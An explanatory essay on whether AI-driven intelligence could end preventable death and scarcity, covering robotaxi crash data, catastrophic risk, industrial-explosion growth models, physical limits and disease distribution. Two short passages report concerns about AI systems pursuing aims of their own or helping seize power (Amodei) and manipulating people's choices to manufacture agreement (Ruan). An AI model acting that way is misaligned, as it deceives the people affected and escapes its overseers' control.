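Self-driving cars are a good test of how far machines can reduce accidents, because they have already driven many miles in ordinary traffic. Waymo, a sister company of Google, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death.

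The 95 per cent figure comes from about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If the human rate is exactly right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85 to 99 per cent. The 82 per cent figure comes from many more crashes, but Waymo takes the human rate from police records and raises it to account for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent.

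In an earlier, peer-reviewed study for Waymo, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) broke down the reduction in crashes by type. The largest reduction was at junctions, where injury crashes with other vehicles fell by 96 per cent, with an interval of 87 to 99 per cent.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently checked Waymo's safety record over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Because companies had to report much smaller bumps than people do, the researchers read a description of each incident and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers (interval 60 to 75)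 and 81 per cent fewer that injured someone (interval 68 to 89).

The injury result comes from only 14 crashes. The reports on another seven didn't record how badly anyone was hurt, and counting all seven as injuries would reduce the gain to about 72 per cent. Results also varied between cities. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and about as many in Austin, where its cars had not driven far.

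Teoh and colleagues point out that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes they studied were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo answers that crashes in which an airbag went off fell by 82 per cent too, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Other limits are harder to answer. Both comparisons leave out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that the other robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can work out how often their cars crash.

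The average for human drivers is a fair standard for judging whether self-driving cars make roads safer. But because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, much of the gain may come from constant attention and obeying speed limits, neither of which takes superhuman intelligence.

The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has long studied the safety of self-driving cars, told The New Republic that Waymo would need a billion miles to show how its cars affect deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had only about one fatal crash in the period studied, so having none is weak evidence that its cars prevent deaths. Over a billion miles, the human rate would produce about 22 fatal crashes.

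The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* responds to such doubts by arguing that the cars put people in harm's way roughly 80 to 90 per cent less often than human drivers do, on a wide range of measures. IIHS found a similar reduction in injuries. Cars that cause so few injuries are unlikely to kill as many people as human drivers do, but nobody has yet measured how much they reduce deaths.

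### Why road deaths would fall slowly

A safer car prevents deaths only on the miles it drives. If such cars drive a share $s$ of all miles and their death rate per mile is lower by a fraction $r$, total deaths fall by a fraction $s \times r$. Cars that are 80 per cent safer and drive 10 per cent of the miles reduce deaths by 8 per cent.

The United States has fewer than 4,000 robotaxis and 285 million registered vehicles, according to The New Republic. The magazine also cites an S&P Global Mobility forecast that autonomous vehicles will make up only 0.5 per cent of the American market for light vehicles by 2035. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the federal road safety agency, guesses that a new safety feature would take 25 years to spread to every car, because people keep their cars for so long.

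If self-driving cars took over another 4 per cent of all miles each year, they would replace human drivers in the same 25 years. If they were 80 per cent safer, deaths would be 32 per cent lower after ten years and 80 per cent lower after 25. Based on today's total, more than 7,000 Americans would still die on the roads each year. More intelligent software could reduce that number further, but manufacturers would still have to build the cars, and people would have to be willing to give up the ones they have.

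Robotaxis could also add to traffic, which Teoh and colleagues warn might cancel some of the benefit. But at Waymo's present injury rate, its cars would cause more injury crashes than they prevented only if they drove more than five miles for every human mile they replaced.

Roads can also remain dangerous even when people know how to make them safer. Seat belts reduce deaths among people in passenger cars by 45 per cent, yet the United States has no national law requiring people to wear them. Roundabouts and better street lighting also save lives and cost relatively little.

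### Dangers that everyone shares

A car crash kills a few people, but a large enough war or pandemic could kill nearly everyone at once, however careful they were to avoid ordinary accidents. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Adding this risk to 50 accidental deaths per 100,000 people a year raises $h$ to 0.0015 and cuts the mean lifespan from 2,000 years to about 670. The table compares other combinations. The risks are illustrative, since nobody knows the real chance of such a catastrophe.

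| Accidental deaths per 100,000 a year | Yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone | Mean lifespan in years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 2,000 |
| 5 | None | 20,000 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 670 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 950 |
| 50 | 0.01% | 1,670 |

If people no longer aged and the risk of catastrophe were 0.1 per cent a year, preventing catastrophes would matter more than preventing ordinary accidents. Making catastrophes ten times rarer would add 1,000 years to life expectancy, compared with less than 300 from making everyday life ten times safer.

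Greater intelligence could reduce some of these shared risks, for example by helping people deflect asteroids or stop natural pandemics. It could also create new ones. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one so far mainly through luck. Nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to make, but nobody knew that until physicists had worked out how the weapons function. If anyone could have built one at home, cities might not have survived.

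He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and acting together. He doesn't claim to have shown this. One remedy he considers is mass surveillance, which could itself be dangerous under a bad government.

The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how many people can use a dangerous technology. Suppose that one person in ten million would use it to destroy civilisation in a given year if they could. If a thousand people have the ability, the yearly risk is about 0.01 per cent. If AI gives the ability to a million people, and the proportion willing to use it stays the same, the yearly risk is almost 10 per cent.

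In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei fears that terrorists might use some of the AI systems in his "country of geniuses" if those systems did whatever they were told. He also fears that the systems could pursue aims of their own, or that a dictator or a company could use them to seize power. He rejects the view that disaster is inevitable, and thinks the odds of overcoming the dangers are good if people act decisively and carefully. He assumes the same level of AI here as in his hopeful essay, so anyone who accepts his forecast of rapid cures has reason to take these dangers seriously.

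Faster technological progress would make the problem harder, because the people deciding how to handle new technology would still think at the same speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The first test of an atomic bomb would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

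The usual reply is that aligned AI systems, meaning ones that reliably do what people intend, would strengthen defence as well. They could help design vaccines, spot new diseases early and repair software before anyone attacked it. Defenders also have more money and computing power than most terrorists. This reply could be right about many threats.

A defence has to work repeatedly. If it stops 99 per cent of attacks and there are 100 independent attempts a year, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 per cent. Defenders could still limit the damage, so one successful attack need not be a catastrophe. A disease would also keep spreading while a new vaccine went through trials. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* grants that aligned superintelligence could solve some of these problems, but argues that others will arrive before it does.

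Nobody can yet say whether the total risk would rise or fall. Lifespans of thousands of years would be possible if defence improved faster than attack. But if attack improved faster, even for a few decades, curing ageing might make little difference to how long most people lived.

### Backups of a mind

Some people hope to escape accidents by storing copies of their minds. Nobody can copy a human mind today, but Sandberg and Armstrong have calculated how much copies would reduce the risk of death. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of destruction in a year, and the chances are independent, the risk of losing all three copies in the same year is one in a million. To keep the risk that low, someone would have to replace each lost copy quickly from a surviving one.

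A fixed number of copies only delays death, because the risk, even at one in a million, stays constant. The number has to keep growing for the person to have some chance of surviving forever, but it can grow very slowly. In this example, adding one copy each time the person's age multiplied by ten would be enough, which means six copies after a million years and nine after a billion.

The copies would give much less protection against a danger they all share. A 0.1 per cent yearly risk of a war that destroys every copy would still limit the mean lifespan to 1,000 years. Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared risks to dominate in practice, so that beyond a certain point extra copies add no protection. Spreading the copies over great distances would help with some of these risks, but not if the universe eventually became unable to support matter that can store information.

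The calculation also counts a restored copy as the same individual. That fits the view that a person survives wherever their memories and character continue. On the rival view, that a person is a particular living body, someone who dies in a crash stays dead, and the backup is a new person who remembers their life. Two copies that wake up at the same time are a problem even for the first view, because they would be two people and could not both be the one who died.

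## From knowledge to material plenty

People already know most of what they would need to know to end poverty, which isn't true of most diseases. Builders know how to put up a warm, dry house, and farmers know how to grow enough food. An architect can design a house once and send the drawings to a million families at almost no cost, but each family still needs land, many tonnes of material, and people or machines to build the house. A better design can reduce the material and work each house takes, but can't eliminate either.

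Whether greater intelligence would bring plenty depends on how far good planning can replace physical things and how fast people and machines could make more of them.

### Intelligence saturation

An AI researcher and an economist, Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, built a model around this distinction. They divide production into a physical part, $P$, and an intelligence part, $I$. The physical part includes whatever acts directly on the world, such as an excavator, a surgeon's hands or a teacher in a classroom. The intelligence part is work that someone could do from anywhere through a computer. Total output follows the same formula as in the earlier example of intelligence and laboratories, except that the two parts can have different weights:

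$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where $\tau$ is the weight of the physical part and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two parts. If σ is below 1 and $P$ stays fixed, output can't rise above

$$\tau^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}\, P$$

however large $I$ becomes. Kording and Marinescu call this levelling off intelligence saturation. Intelligence helps people waste less of what their tools can do, and once nothing is wasted, more intelligence adds nothing.

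With equal weights, this is the earlier example. The table adds more values of σ and shows what happens if the physical part also grows. Output starts at 1, when $P$ and $I$ are both 1.

| σ | Output if $I$ rises to 100 and $P$ stays at 1 | Highest possible output if $P$ stays at 1 | Output if $I$ rises to 100 and $P$ to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 21 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit | 32 |
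| 2 | 30 | No limit | 43 |

The choice of σ changes the result by a factor of 15 if the physical part stays fixed, but by a factor of only about 2.4 if the physical part grows tenfold. With tenfold growth, even the most pessimistic row shows an eighteenfold gain. Most of the dispute about AI and plenty is over the value of σ and whether $P$ stays fixed.

Nobody has measured how well intelligence replaces physical inputs, so Kording and Marinescu set σ to 0.6, an estimate of how well machines and workers replace one another in American factories. The weight $\tau$ matters almost as much and is no better known. They set it to 0.2 because that value illustrates a pattern in wages that interested them. With these values, the highest possible output is about 11 instead of 2.8. The model gives strong reason to believe that output has a limit for any fixed stock of physical things, but little indication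 of how high that limit is.

They have better evidence that the physical part grows slowly. The price of having an AI do a given task halves about every six months. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, and the decline is slowing. At the rate AI prices are falling, the same proportional drop would take about 14 months. The stock of American capital (machines, buildings and equipment) grew by 3.4 per cent a year from 1987 to 2024, a rate that doubles it in about 21 years.

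Workers who lose their jobs to AI could move into physical work, but this would help only a little. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, 30 per cent of workers do physical work. If everyone else joined them and the number of machines stayed the same, physical output would grow by only about 70 per cent, because more workers would be sharing each machine.

### Robots that build robots

The strongest objection to intelligence saturation is that $P$ need not stay fixed. Robots can help build more robots, and the factories and power stations they need. If AI can run these robots without human help, it can use its intelligence to produce physical capital, and the stock of capital can grow as fast as it can copy itself. Writers on AI call this an industrial explosion.

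In *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), the physicist Damon Binder estimated the fastest rate at which the whole system of industries could reproduce itself. He used government input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from every other. For example, a steel mill needs ore, electricity and machinery, and a machinery factory needs steel.

A one-industry economy shows the principle. Suppose each dollar's worth of equipment produces $a$ dollars of new goods a year after paying for materials, a share $\delta$ of the equipment wears out each year, and people consume a share $c$ of the new goods. The stock of equipment then grows at the rate

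$$g = a(1-c) - \delta$$

If $a$ is 0.7 and $\delta$ is 0.1, and people put everything back into production, $g$ is 0.6 and the stock doubles in about 14 months. If they consume 40 per cent of the new goods, it doubles in about 26 months. Today's economy can't grow nearly this fast because new machines need workers and the number of workers can't double in a year, a limit that an AI workforce would remove.

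Binder's full calculation gives similar results. The economy would double in 1.2 years if factories ran as hard as they would in a national emergency, and in nine months if they never stopped. Including a plausible amount of consumption raises these doubling times to 2.2 and 1.2 years. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought had already estimated in 2025 that a fully automated economy could double in about a year.

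Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000. A robot that works almost around the clock does about $260,000 worth of work a year at American wages, so it pays for itself in six weeks. His estimate is cautious in assuming no new technology beyond full automation, but much less cautious in assuming full automation itself, because no robot today can do all the physical work that people do.

The calculation also describes an economy already arranged for rapid growth, full of machine shops and metal works. Binder thinks the present American economy would need several years to reach that state. People would have to wait for many of the houses while the robots built factories.

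Readers of Binder's essay raised two other objections. One was that demand would run out first, because nobody wants a new car every other day. Others answered that governments could spend almost any amount on an arms race. That would sustain growth without making anyone's life more comfortable. Another reader thought that advanced computer chips could limit growth, since the machines that make them take so long to build. Binder doubts this because chips are a small part of the necessary capital, but he concedes that a bottleneck inside a larger industry might not show up in his tables.

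Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a more abstract argument in 2023 that AI could cause explosive growth by automating the production of both goods and ideas. Twice as many machines and AI workers can make twice as many goods. If some of those workers also find better methods, output more than doubles, and the next doubling can come sooner. Writers on the subject often count growth of 30 per cent a year as explosive, a rate at which output doubles every 2.6 years.

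### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose growth model underlies the calculations of the AI feedback loop, thinks the gains will come much more slowly. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats the whole economy as a set of tasks that are all necessary, as Tadepalli and Benjamin Jones do with research. It calls the worst-performed tasks "weak links". A factory with perfect designs and free electricity can still produce nothing if a supplier fails to deliver one part.

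Most of the benefit arrives late. Suppose, for example, that σ between tasks is 0.5, and AI suddenly does some of them infinitely well while the people and machines on the other tasks stay where they are. Total output rises by about 2 per cent if the automated tasks made up 2 per cent of its value, doubles if they made up half, rises tenfold if they made up 90 per cent, and rises a hundredfold if they made up 99 per cent. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth accelerates only once the vast majority of the weak links are gone. He adds that weak links may bring the dangers sooner than the benefits, because an attacker can do great harm by breaking just one.

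Applying their model to American data, Jones and Tonetti estimate that the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automation therefore raises productivity mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened, even though the machines already in use would have kept improving. These results depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each period.

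They then ran the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, which has automated unusually fast, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. No real economy would reach infinite income, but the difference between the two scenarios shows how much growth depends on the pace of automation. The paper is a draft, and its numbers may change, according to a note on its first page.

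Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between the two camps to how seriously each takes weak links. Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, gives another reason in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). He notes that Jones's fastest scenario has the economy growing by 13 per cent a year in 2040. He expects at least 30 per cent, mainly because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones allows.

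The two calculations conflict less than they seem to. Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow after AI has taken over every task. Jones and Tonetti estimate how long it might take to get there, and in their model too, growth explodes when the last weak link disappears. Binder writes that predictions of slow growth amount to predictions that full automation won't happen, which he calls a claim about technology rather than economics. It is also partly a claim about law and custom, because people may not allow machines to do some tasks that machines could do.

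A third argument starts from a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which AI can do any human task given enough computing power. The share of the economy's income paid as wages then shrinks towards zero. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, objects that physical work is much harder to automate than thinking. Moravec's paradox is the observation that mathematics is easy for machines but walking or folding laundry is hard. Bara shows that workers keep a lasting share of income if AI can never do some essential physical task, or if computing power stops growing.

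In Bara's example, AI takes over the thinking after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92, but the second estimate relies on a starting number that is too low. Bara assumes $10^{22}$ calculations a year for the whole world, while by Binder's figures a single server with eight AI chips does almost $10^{24}$ a year. Bara's number looks like the world's computing power per second. If so, his own assumptions give about six years for the physical work.

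The argument is also about who gets the income, and it does not rule out material plenty. Bara's example sets σ between thinking and physical work at 1. In that case, output would keep growing at half the rate of computing power even if people did all the physical work forever.

### Baumol's cost disease

Weak links also change what is expensive. In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen noticed that a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time to perform as it did in the 19th century, while manufacturers make far more with each hour of work. Musicians' wages still have to rise, or musicians would leave for better-paid jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods, a pattern now known as Baumol's cost disease.

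Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each of whom can make one unit of goods or provide one unit of personal care, and people want equal amounts of both. Fifty workers do each job, so there are 50 units of each. Robots then make each goods worker ten times as productive. About 9 workers now make the goods and 91 provide care, and people get 91 units of each. The price of care has risen tenfold relative to goods, and its share of spending has risen from half to 91 per cent.

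People in this economy are much better off, even though they may complain about the cost of care. But even if the factories became infinitely productive, output would only double, because once every worker was a carer there would be nobody left to hire. To go further, people would have to accept care from machines or want less of it. How far they would accept a machine nurse or teacher depends on human preferences, which neither engineering nor greater intelligence settles.

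### Energy and minerals

Binder's robots can multiply themselves, but they can't multiply the planet. They would need energy and minerals, and he has studied both in detail.

Energy is the tightest constraint Binder found in *The AI industrial explosion part 4*. A power station has to produce as much energy as its construction used before it can add anything to the economy. He puts the fastest possible doubling time at about seven months with today's energy sources, or about 17 months if electricity from ordinary solar farms replaces fossil fuels.

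He thinks engineers could do much better by designing solar panels to last one year instead of 25. Such panels would need far less material. Including batteries, power lines up to 1,000 kilometres long and the factories that make all of these, the system could double in about 16 days. Nobody has built such a system, and it relies on perovskite solar cells, which manufacturers don't yet make on a large scale. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips might limit growth instead, because they have longer supply chains.

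Intelligence can't indefinitely reduce the energy needed to make materials. The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum for turning ore into metal. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed the ratio. A superintelligence could therefore at most halve the energy needed to make a kilogram of aluminium, though it might find ways to use less aluminium.

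Minerals are less of an obstacle than one might expect. Copper is among the most difficult cases. Miners dug ore that was about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and dig ore that is about 0.5 per cent copper today, so they process four times as much rock for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates that mines would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper if the economy were ten times its present size. Below about 0.1 per cent, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock instead of forming their own grains, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

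Binder's answer is to replace scarce raw materials with other materials, so Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a summary of an interview with Binder, does not consider scarcity "a hard barrier". Aluminium, for example, can replace copper in cables. It conducts electricity less well, but it is so light that an aluminium cable carrying the same current weighs half as much. It also makes up about 8 per cent of the earth's crust. Substitution works less well in motors, which are about 30 per cent larger when wound with aluminium.

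Some limits come sooner. Binder calculates that quadrupling the world's stock of capital with present methods would use up most of the remaining oil. His solar power system would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts (TW), roughly five times the world's present energy use. Iodine is also available from seawater at a higher price, and he thinks engineers could design solar cells without caesium.

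Land area sets a higher limit. Covering all land with solar panels would produce about 6,000 TW, roughly 300 times current energy use, but would leave no room for farms, forests or people. If energy use doubled every 1.2 years, it would reach that level in ten years.

### Heat

Even unlimited energy would leave the problem of heat. All the energy people use ends up as heat, which the earth can lose only by radiating it into space. DSHR's Blog (2026) calls this the "Kelvin Limit", a name Nachtrieb and Smith use in a list of five limits on the growth of AI data centres. Fusion power and fossil fuels add heat that would not otherwise be there. Solar power mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the earth anyway, although dark panels absorb more of it than pale ground.

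The heat released by human energy use currently warms the planet very little. Energy use of 20 TW, spread over the earth's surface, comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre. A hundred times as much would add about 4 watts per square metre, roughly the same as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which scientists expect to warm the planet by about 3°C.

Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* calculates that if energy use grew tenfold every century, it would exceed all the sunlight reaching the earth in about 400 years. If it doubled every 1.2 years, that would take 16 years. Explosive industrial growth powered by fusion would therefore have to stop, or move off the planet, within about a decade.

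Industry could use far more energy in space than on earth. The sun gives off about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts, and less than one part in two billion reaches the earth. Asteroids contain metals, and a factory in space can radiate its heat without warming the earth. But robots would have to build the mines and factories there first, and any energy sent down to earth would still end up as heat. Energy use that doubled every 1.2 years would also reach the sun's entire output in little more than 50 years.

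### The post-growth case

Some economists think that trying to grow this fast would do more harm than the shortages it was meant to end. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue for post-growth economics, whose supporters want rich countries to stop treating economic growth as a goal. They point out that people have already crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", which are estimates of how much damage the climate, fresh water, wildlife and other natural systems can safely take. Forests and oceans can absorb only so much waste, and robots can't simply manufacture more forests and oceans to absorb the rest.

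O'Neill and colleagues think explosive growth driven by AI could be catastrophic for the environment. They argue that output has always been closely tied to the use of energy and materials. If output grows tenfold, the damage per unit has to fall by 90 per cent to keep total damage where it is. They also expect a rebound effect. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners usually produce more, so total use of energy and materials falls by less than the efficiency gain or even rises.

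The usual reply is that how much damage output causes depends on technology. Britain's greenhouse gas emissions have fallen by about half since 1990 while its economy has grown, though part of the fall came from importing goods that factories abroad now make. Cheap clean energy could also let people pull carbon dioxide out of the air or recycle materials that are now too expensive to recover. This reply is most convincing for carbon and weaker for land and wildlife, because cheaper energy does not bring back extinct species.

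O'Neill and colleagues propose resource caps, legal limits on how much of a resource people may use in total. A cap would stop the rebound, because people could not respond to savings by extracting more. In Kording and Marinescu's terms, it would hold part of $P$ fixed, so σ would again determine how much better off intelligence could make people.

Post-growth economists aim for plenty in the sense of "enough for all within planetary boundaries". They want everybody to have food, shelter and care, but doubt that endless growth is the way to provide them.

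### What AI has added to output so far

The evidence so far shows large gains in particular tasks and much smaller gains across whole economies. In some of the early studies that Kording and Marinescu collected, AI raised productivity in a single task or job by 15 to 56 per cent. In studies that covered every industry, Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time, and an American survey from late 2024 found a saving of 1.4 per cent across all workers. All these results predate the AI agents that now write much of the code at AI companies, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

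Kording and Marinescu also point to computers and the internet, which added at most one percentage point to annual growth. This is better evidence of saturation because it covers decades, though computers never replaced most human thinking.

A gain in one task can also lead to a smaller gain in the finished product. Suppose AI let programmers write 180 per cent more code, but they released only 30 per cent more programs. If coding and everything else that goes into a release had equal weight, and only coding had increased, the formula above would fit these figures with a σ of about 0.3, well below the 0.6 that Kording and Marinescu assume.

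Software has almost no physical part, so a shortage of materials could not explain such a gap. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check the code and persuade people to use it. The gap would therefore support Jones and Tonetti's weak links more than Kording and Marinescu's physical limit. The gap could also narrow later if AI took over some of the remaining tasks and companies reorganised around code that is easy to produce.

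The AI industry itself is now short of electric power and memory chips. Its companies have plenty of money and every reason to spend it, but a new chip factory or power line takes years to build. One reader of Binder's essay called computer memory a good indicator of what happens when people try to speed up an economy. In such a shortage, prices rise long before production does. These shortages show that a large advance in AI doesn't by itself produce the equipment AI needs. Rapid growth may still be possible, though, since people are still doing most of the building.

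### What could become cheap

Whether a house would become cheap depends on the price of land where it stands. Suppose building a house today costs 35 units for labour, 30 for materials and 10 for design and paperwork, and that robots and AI cut these to 3, 15 and 1. Where the land costs 5, the total price falls from 80 to 24, a drop of 70 per cent. Where the land costs 60, it falls from 135 to 79, a drop of only 41 per cent. Richer buyers might then bid up the land price and cancel some of the saving.

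Food, clothing, tools, electricity and medicines could fall in price by a larger fraction than city housing, because most of their cost comes from work and equipment that robots could supply. This would be post-scarcity in the modest sense that fits Keynes's forecast, in which necessities take almost no human labour. Limits on land and heat would still prevent everybody from having unlimited amounts of everything. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) also denies that human-level AI would end scarcity. She lists things that might stay scarce, including energy, land, minerals, human attention, care, trusted institutions and goods whose value depends on rank.

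Making necessities cheap would take far less growth than an industrial explosion could supply. Adjusted for price differences, world output per person is a little over a quarter of the American level, so two doublings would raise the average to about that level. At Binder's slower rate, with part of the output going to consumption, two doublings would take less than five years. At 3.4 per cent a year, the rate at which American capital has grown, they would take about 41 years.

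If energy use rose in step, it would reach about 80 TW. That is below the point at which Binder's solar power system runs out of known iodine and caesium, and the waste heat would be about 4 per cent of the heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The oil would not last and burning coal instead would badly damage the climate, so this much growth would still require moving away from fossil fuels. No known law of physics prevents that. Even if the average reached the American level, many people could still lack a decent house, because that also depends on who owns the robots and the land.

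## Distribution, consent and competition between people

Doctors have known how to cure tuberculosis (TB) since the 1950s, when they began treating it with combinations of antibiotics. Yet the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that TB killed about 1.13 million people in 2025 (Shetty, 2026, *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*). These deaths count against step 2 of the argument, which assumes that limits persist because nobody knows how to remove them.

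### A disease that people know how to cure

Tuberculosis treatment has saved about 86 million lives since 2000, according to Nigerian Tribune's *10.6 million people develop TB, 1.1 million die globally in 2025* (2026), but it does not reach everyone who needs it. Of the 10.6 million people who fell ill in 2025, health services diagnosed and reported only 8.4 million. About 370,000 people developed a form that resists one of the main drugs, and 42 per cent of them received treatment for it.

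Lack of money explains much of the gap. Countries and donors spent $6.6 billion on TB in 2025, while WHO's target for 2027 is $22 billion a year. The $15.4 billion shortfall is about a ninth of what drug companies spend each year on testing drugs in people. Patients are short of money too, and Smith (2026), in *WHO report*, names household costs as a major barrier to diagnosis and treatment. allAfrica's *Tuberculose* (2026) lists undernutrition first among the risk factors, ahead of HIV, diabetes, smoking and alcohol.

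Deaths can also rise while medical knowledge stays the same or improves. A WHO director warned that long-term cuts in foreign aid could cause up to 2 million extra TB deaths between 2025 and 2035, according to MedicalBrief. The cuts did no clear damage in 2025, partly because governments in affected countries increased their own spending.

New knowledge would still help. The rate of new TB cases fell by only 14 per cent between 2015 and 2025, and at that pace the 80 per cent fall that WHO wants by 2030 would take more than a century. WHO's *TB research and innovation* (2025) says the targets for 2035 are out of reach without substantial breakthroughs, such as a new vaccine. Better tools are already finding patients whom clinics would have missed, though somebody still has to buy the tools and pay for the treatment. India has sent health workers into communities with handheld, AI-assisted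 X-ray machines. Its campaign screened more than 280 million people in about 16 months and found some 3.9 million with TB, nearly 1.3 million of whom had no symptoms, according to Hindustan Times' *Global TB Report 2026* (2026).

### Famine without a shortage of food

The economist Amartya Sen found a similar pattern in famines. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he examined the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed perhaps three million people. By his figures, Bengal had only about 5 per cent less food than its average over the previous five years, and more than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice faster than farm labourers' wages rose. In Bangladesh in 1974, people starved even though there was more food per person than in the year before or the year after.

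Sen said the victims lacked "entitlement", the set of goods a person can legally get with what they own, earn or receive from others. A labourer who earns 10 rupees a week can buy 5 kilograms of rice at 2 rupees a kilogram. If the price rises to 6 rupees, the same wage buys only 1.7 kilograms, even if the shops hold as much rice as before.

Some historians dispute the harvest figures for Bengal and think there was a real shortage. If they are right, Sen loses one of his examples, but he needed only to show that a famine can happen without a shortage. He never claimed that shortages don't cause famines.

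People may not benefit from an existing remedy because they are not entitled to it, refuse it, fail to coordinate on using it, or want incompatible things. Greater intelligence would not help equally with these four social obstacles.

Greater intelligence could help the poor by making goods cheaper, or by spotting a famine early enough for a government to hand out food or cash. But Amodei is less confident about AI reducing inequality than about AI inventing new technology. By his figures, output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Amodei writes that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the United States and did little for sub-Saharan Africa.

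He is most hopeful about health, and guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His best reason is that research can make a remedy easier to deliver. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because people need treatment every time they catch it. A vaccine that works after a single dose would need far less organisation. For some diseases, releasing mosquitoes infected with a bacterium that stops them carrying the disease would need even less. Intelligence is better at developing remedies like these than at solving distribution problems directly.

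Amodei's hopes for incomes are less well supported. In what he calls a dream scenario, poor countries grow by 20 per cent a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI advice and half from new technology spreading by itself. He calculates that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present output per person, about $13,000, in 5 to 10 years. Starting from $2,000 per person, growth of 20 per cent a year gives about $12,400 after ten years if the population stays the same size, and about $9,700 if it grows by 2.5 per cent a year, roughly its present rate. Several East Asian economies have sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year, but nobody has shown that a whole continent can grow twice as fast. Amodei also expects corruption and weak institutions to hinder growth, and governments would have to choose to follow the AI advice.

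### When people refuse

Amodei lists "constraints from humans" among the things that limit what intelligence can achieve. An AI could get some results faster by breaking laws or harming people, but he says an aligned AI would not want to. He also thinks it would be wrong to coerce people who opt out of AI's benefits. If he is right, some limits would remain even with enough knowledge and money, because removing them would mean overriding somebody's decision.

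Many countries already let competent adults refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, even if it would save their life. Anyone who wants to abolish preventable death while respecting such refusals can promise only that nobody will die of a preventable cause unless they refuse treatment.

Refusal is harder to accept when it puts others at risk. If each person with a disease would infect $R$ others in a population without immunity, the disease stops spreading once the immune share reaches

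$$1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

A person with measles infects about 15 others when nobody is immune, so about 93 per cent of people need to be immune to stop it spreading. If 10 per cent refuse the vaccine, measles can keep spreading even if the vaccine is perfect, because it immunises only the people who take it. A superintelligence could look for a cure instead, or try to change people's minds about the vaccine.

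Persuasion can undermine the consent it is meant to obtain. Ruan warns that AI systems can influence people's choices while responding to them, and so become very good at satisfying wants they helped to create. If an AI used whatever argument or trick worked best, people's agreement to a treatment would no longer be good evidence that they wanted it. Explaining the facts honestly is safer, but some people will understand them and still refuse.

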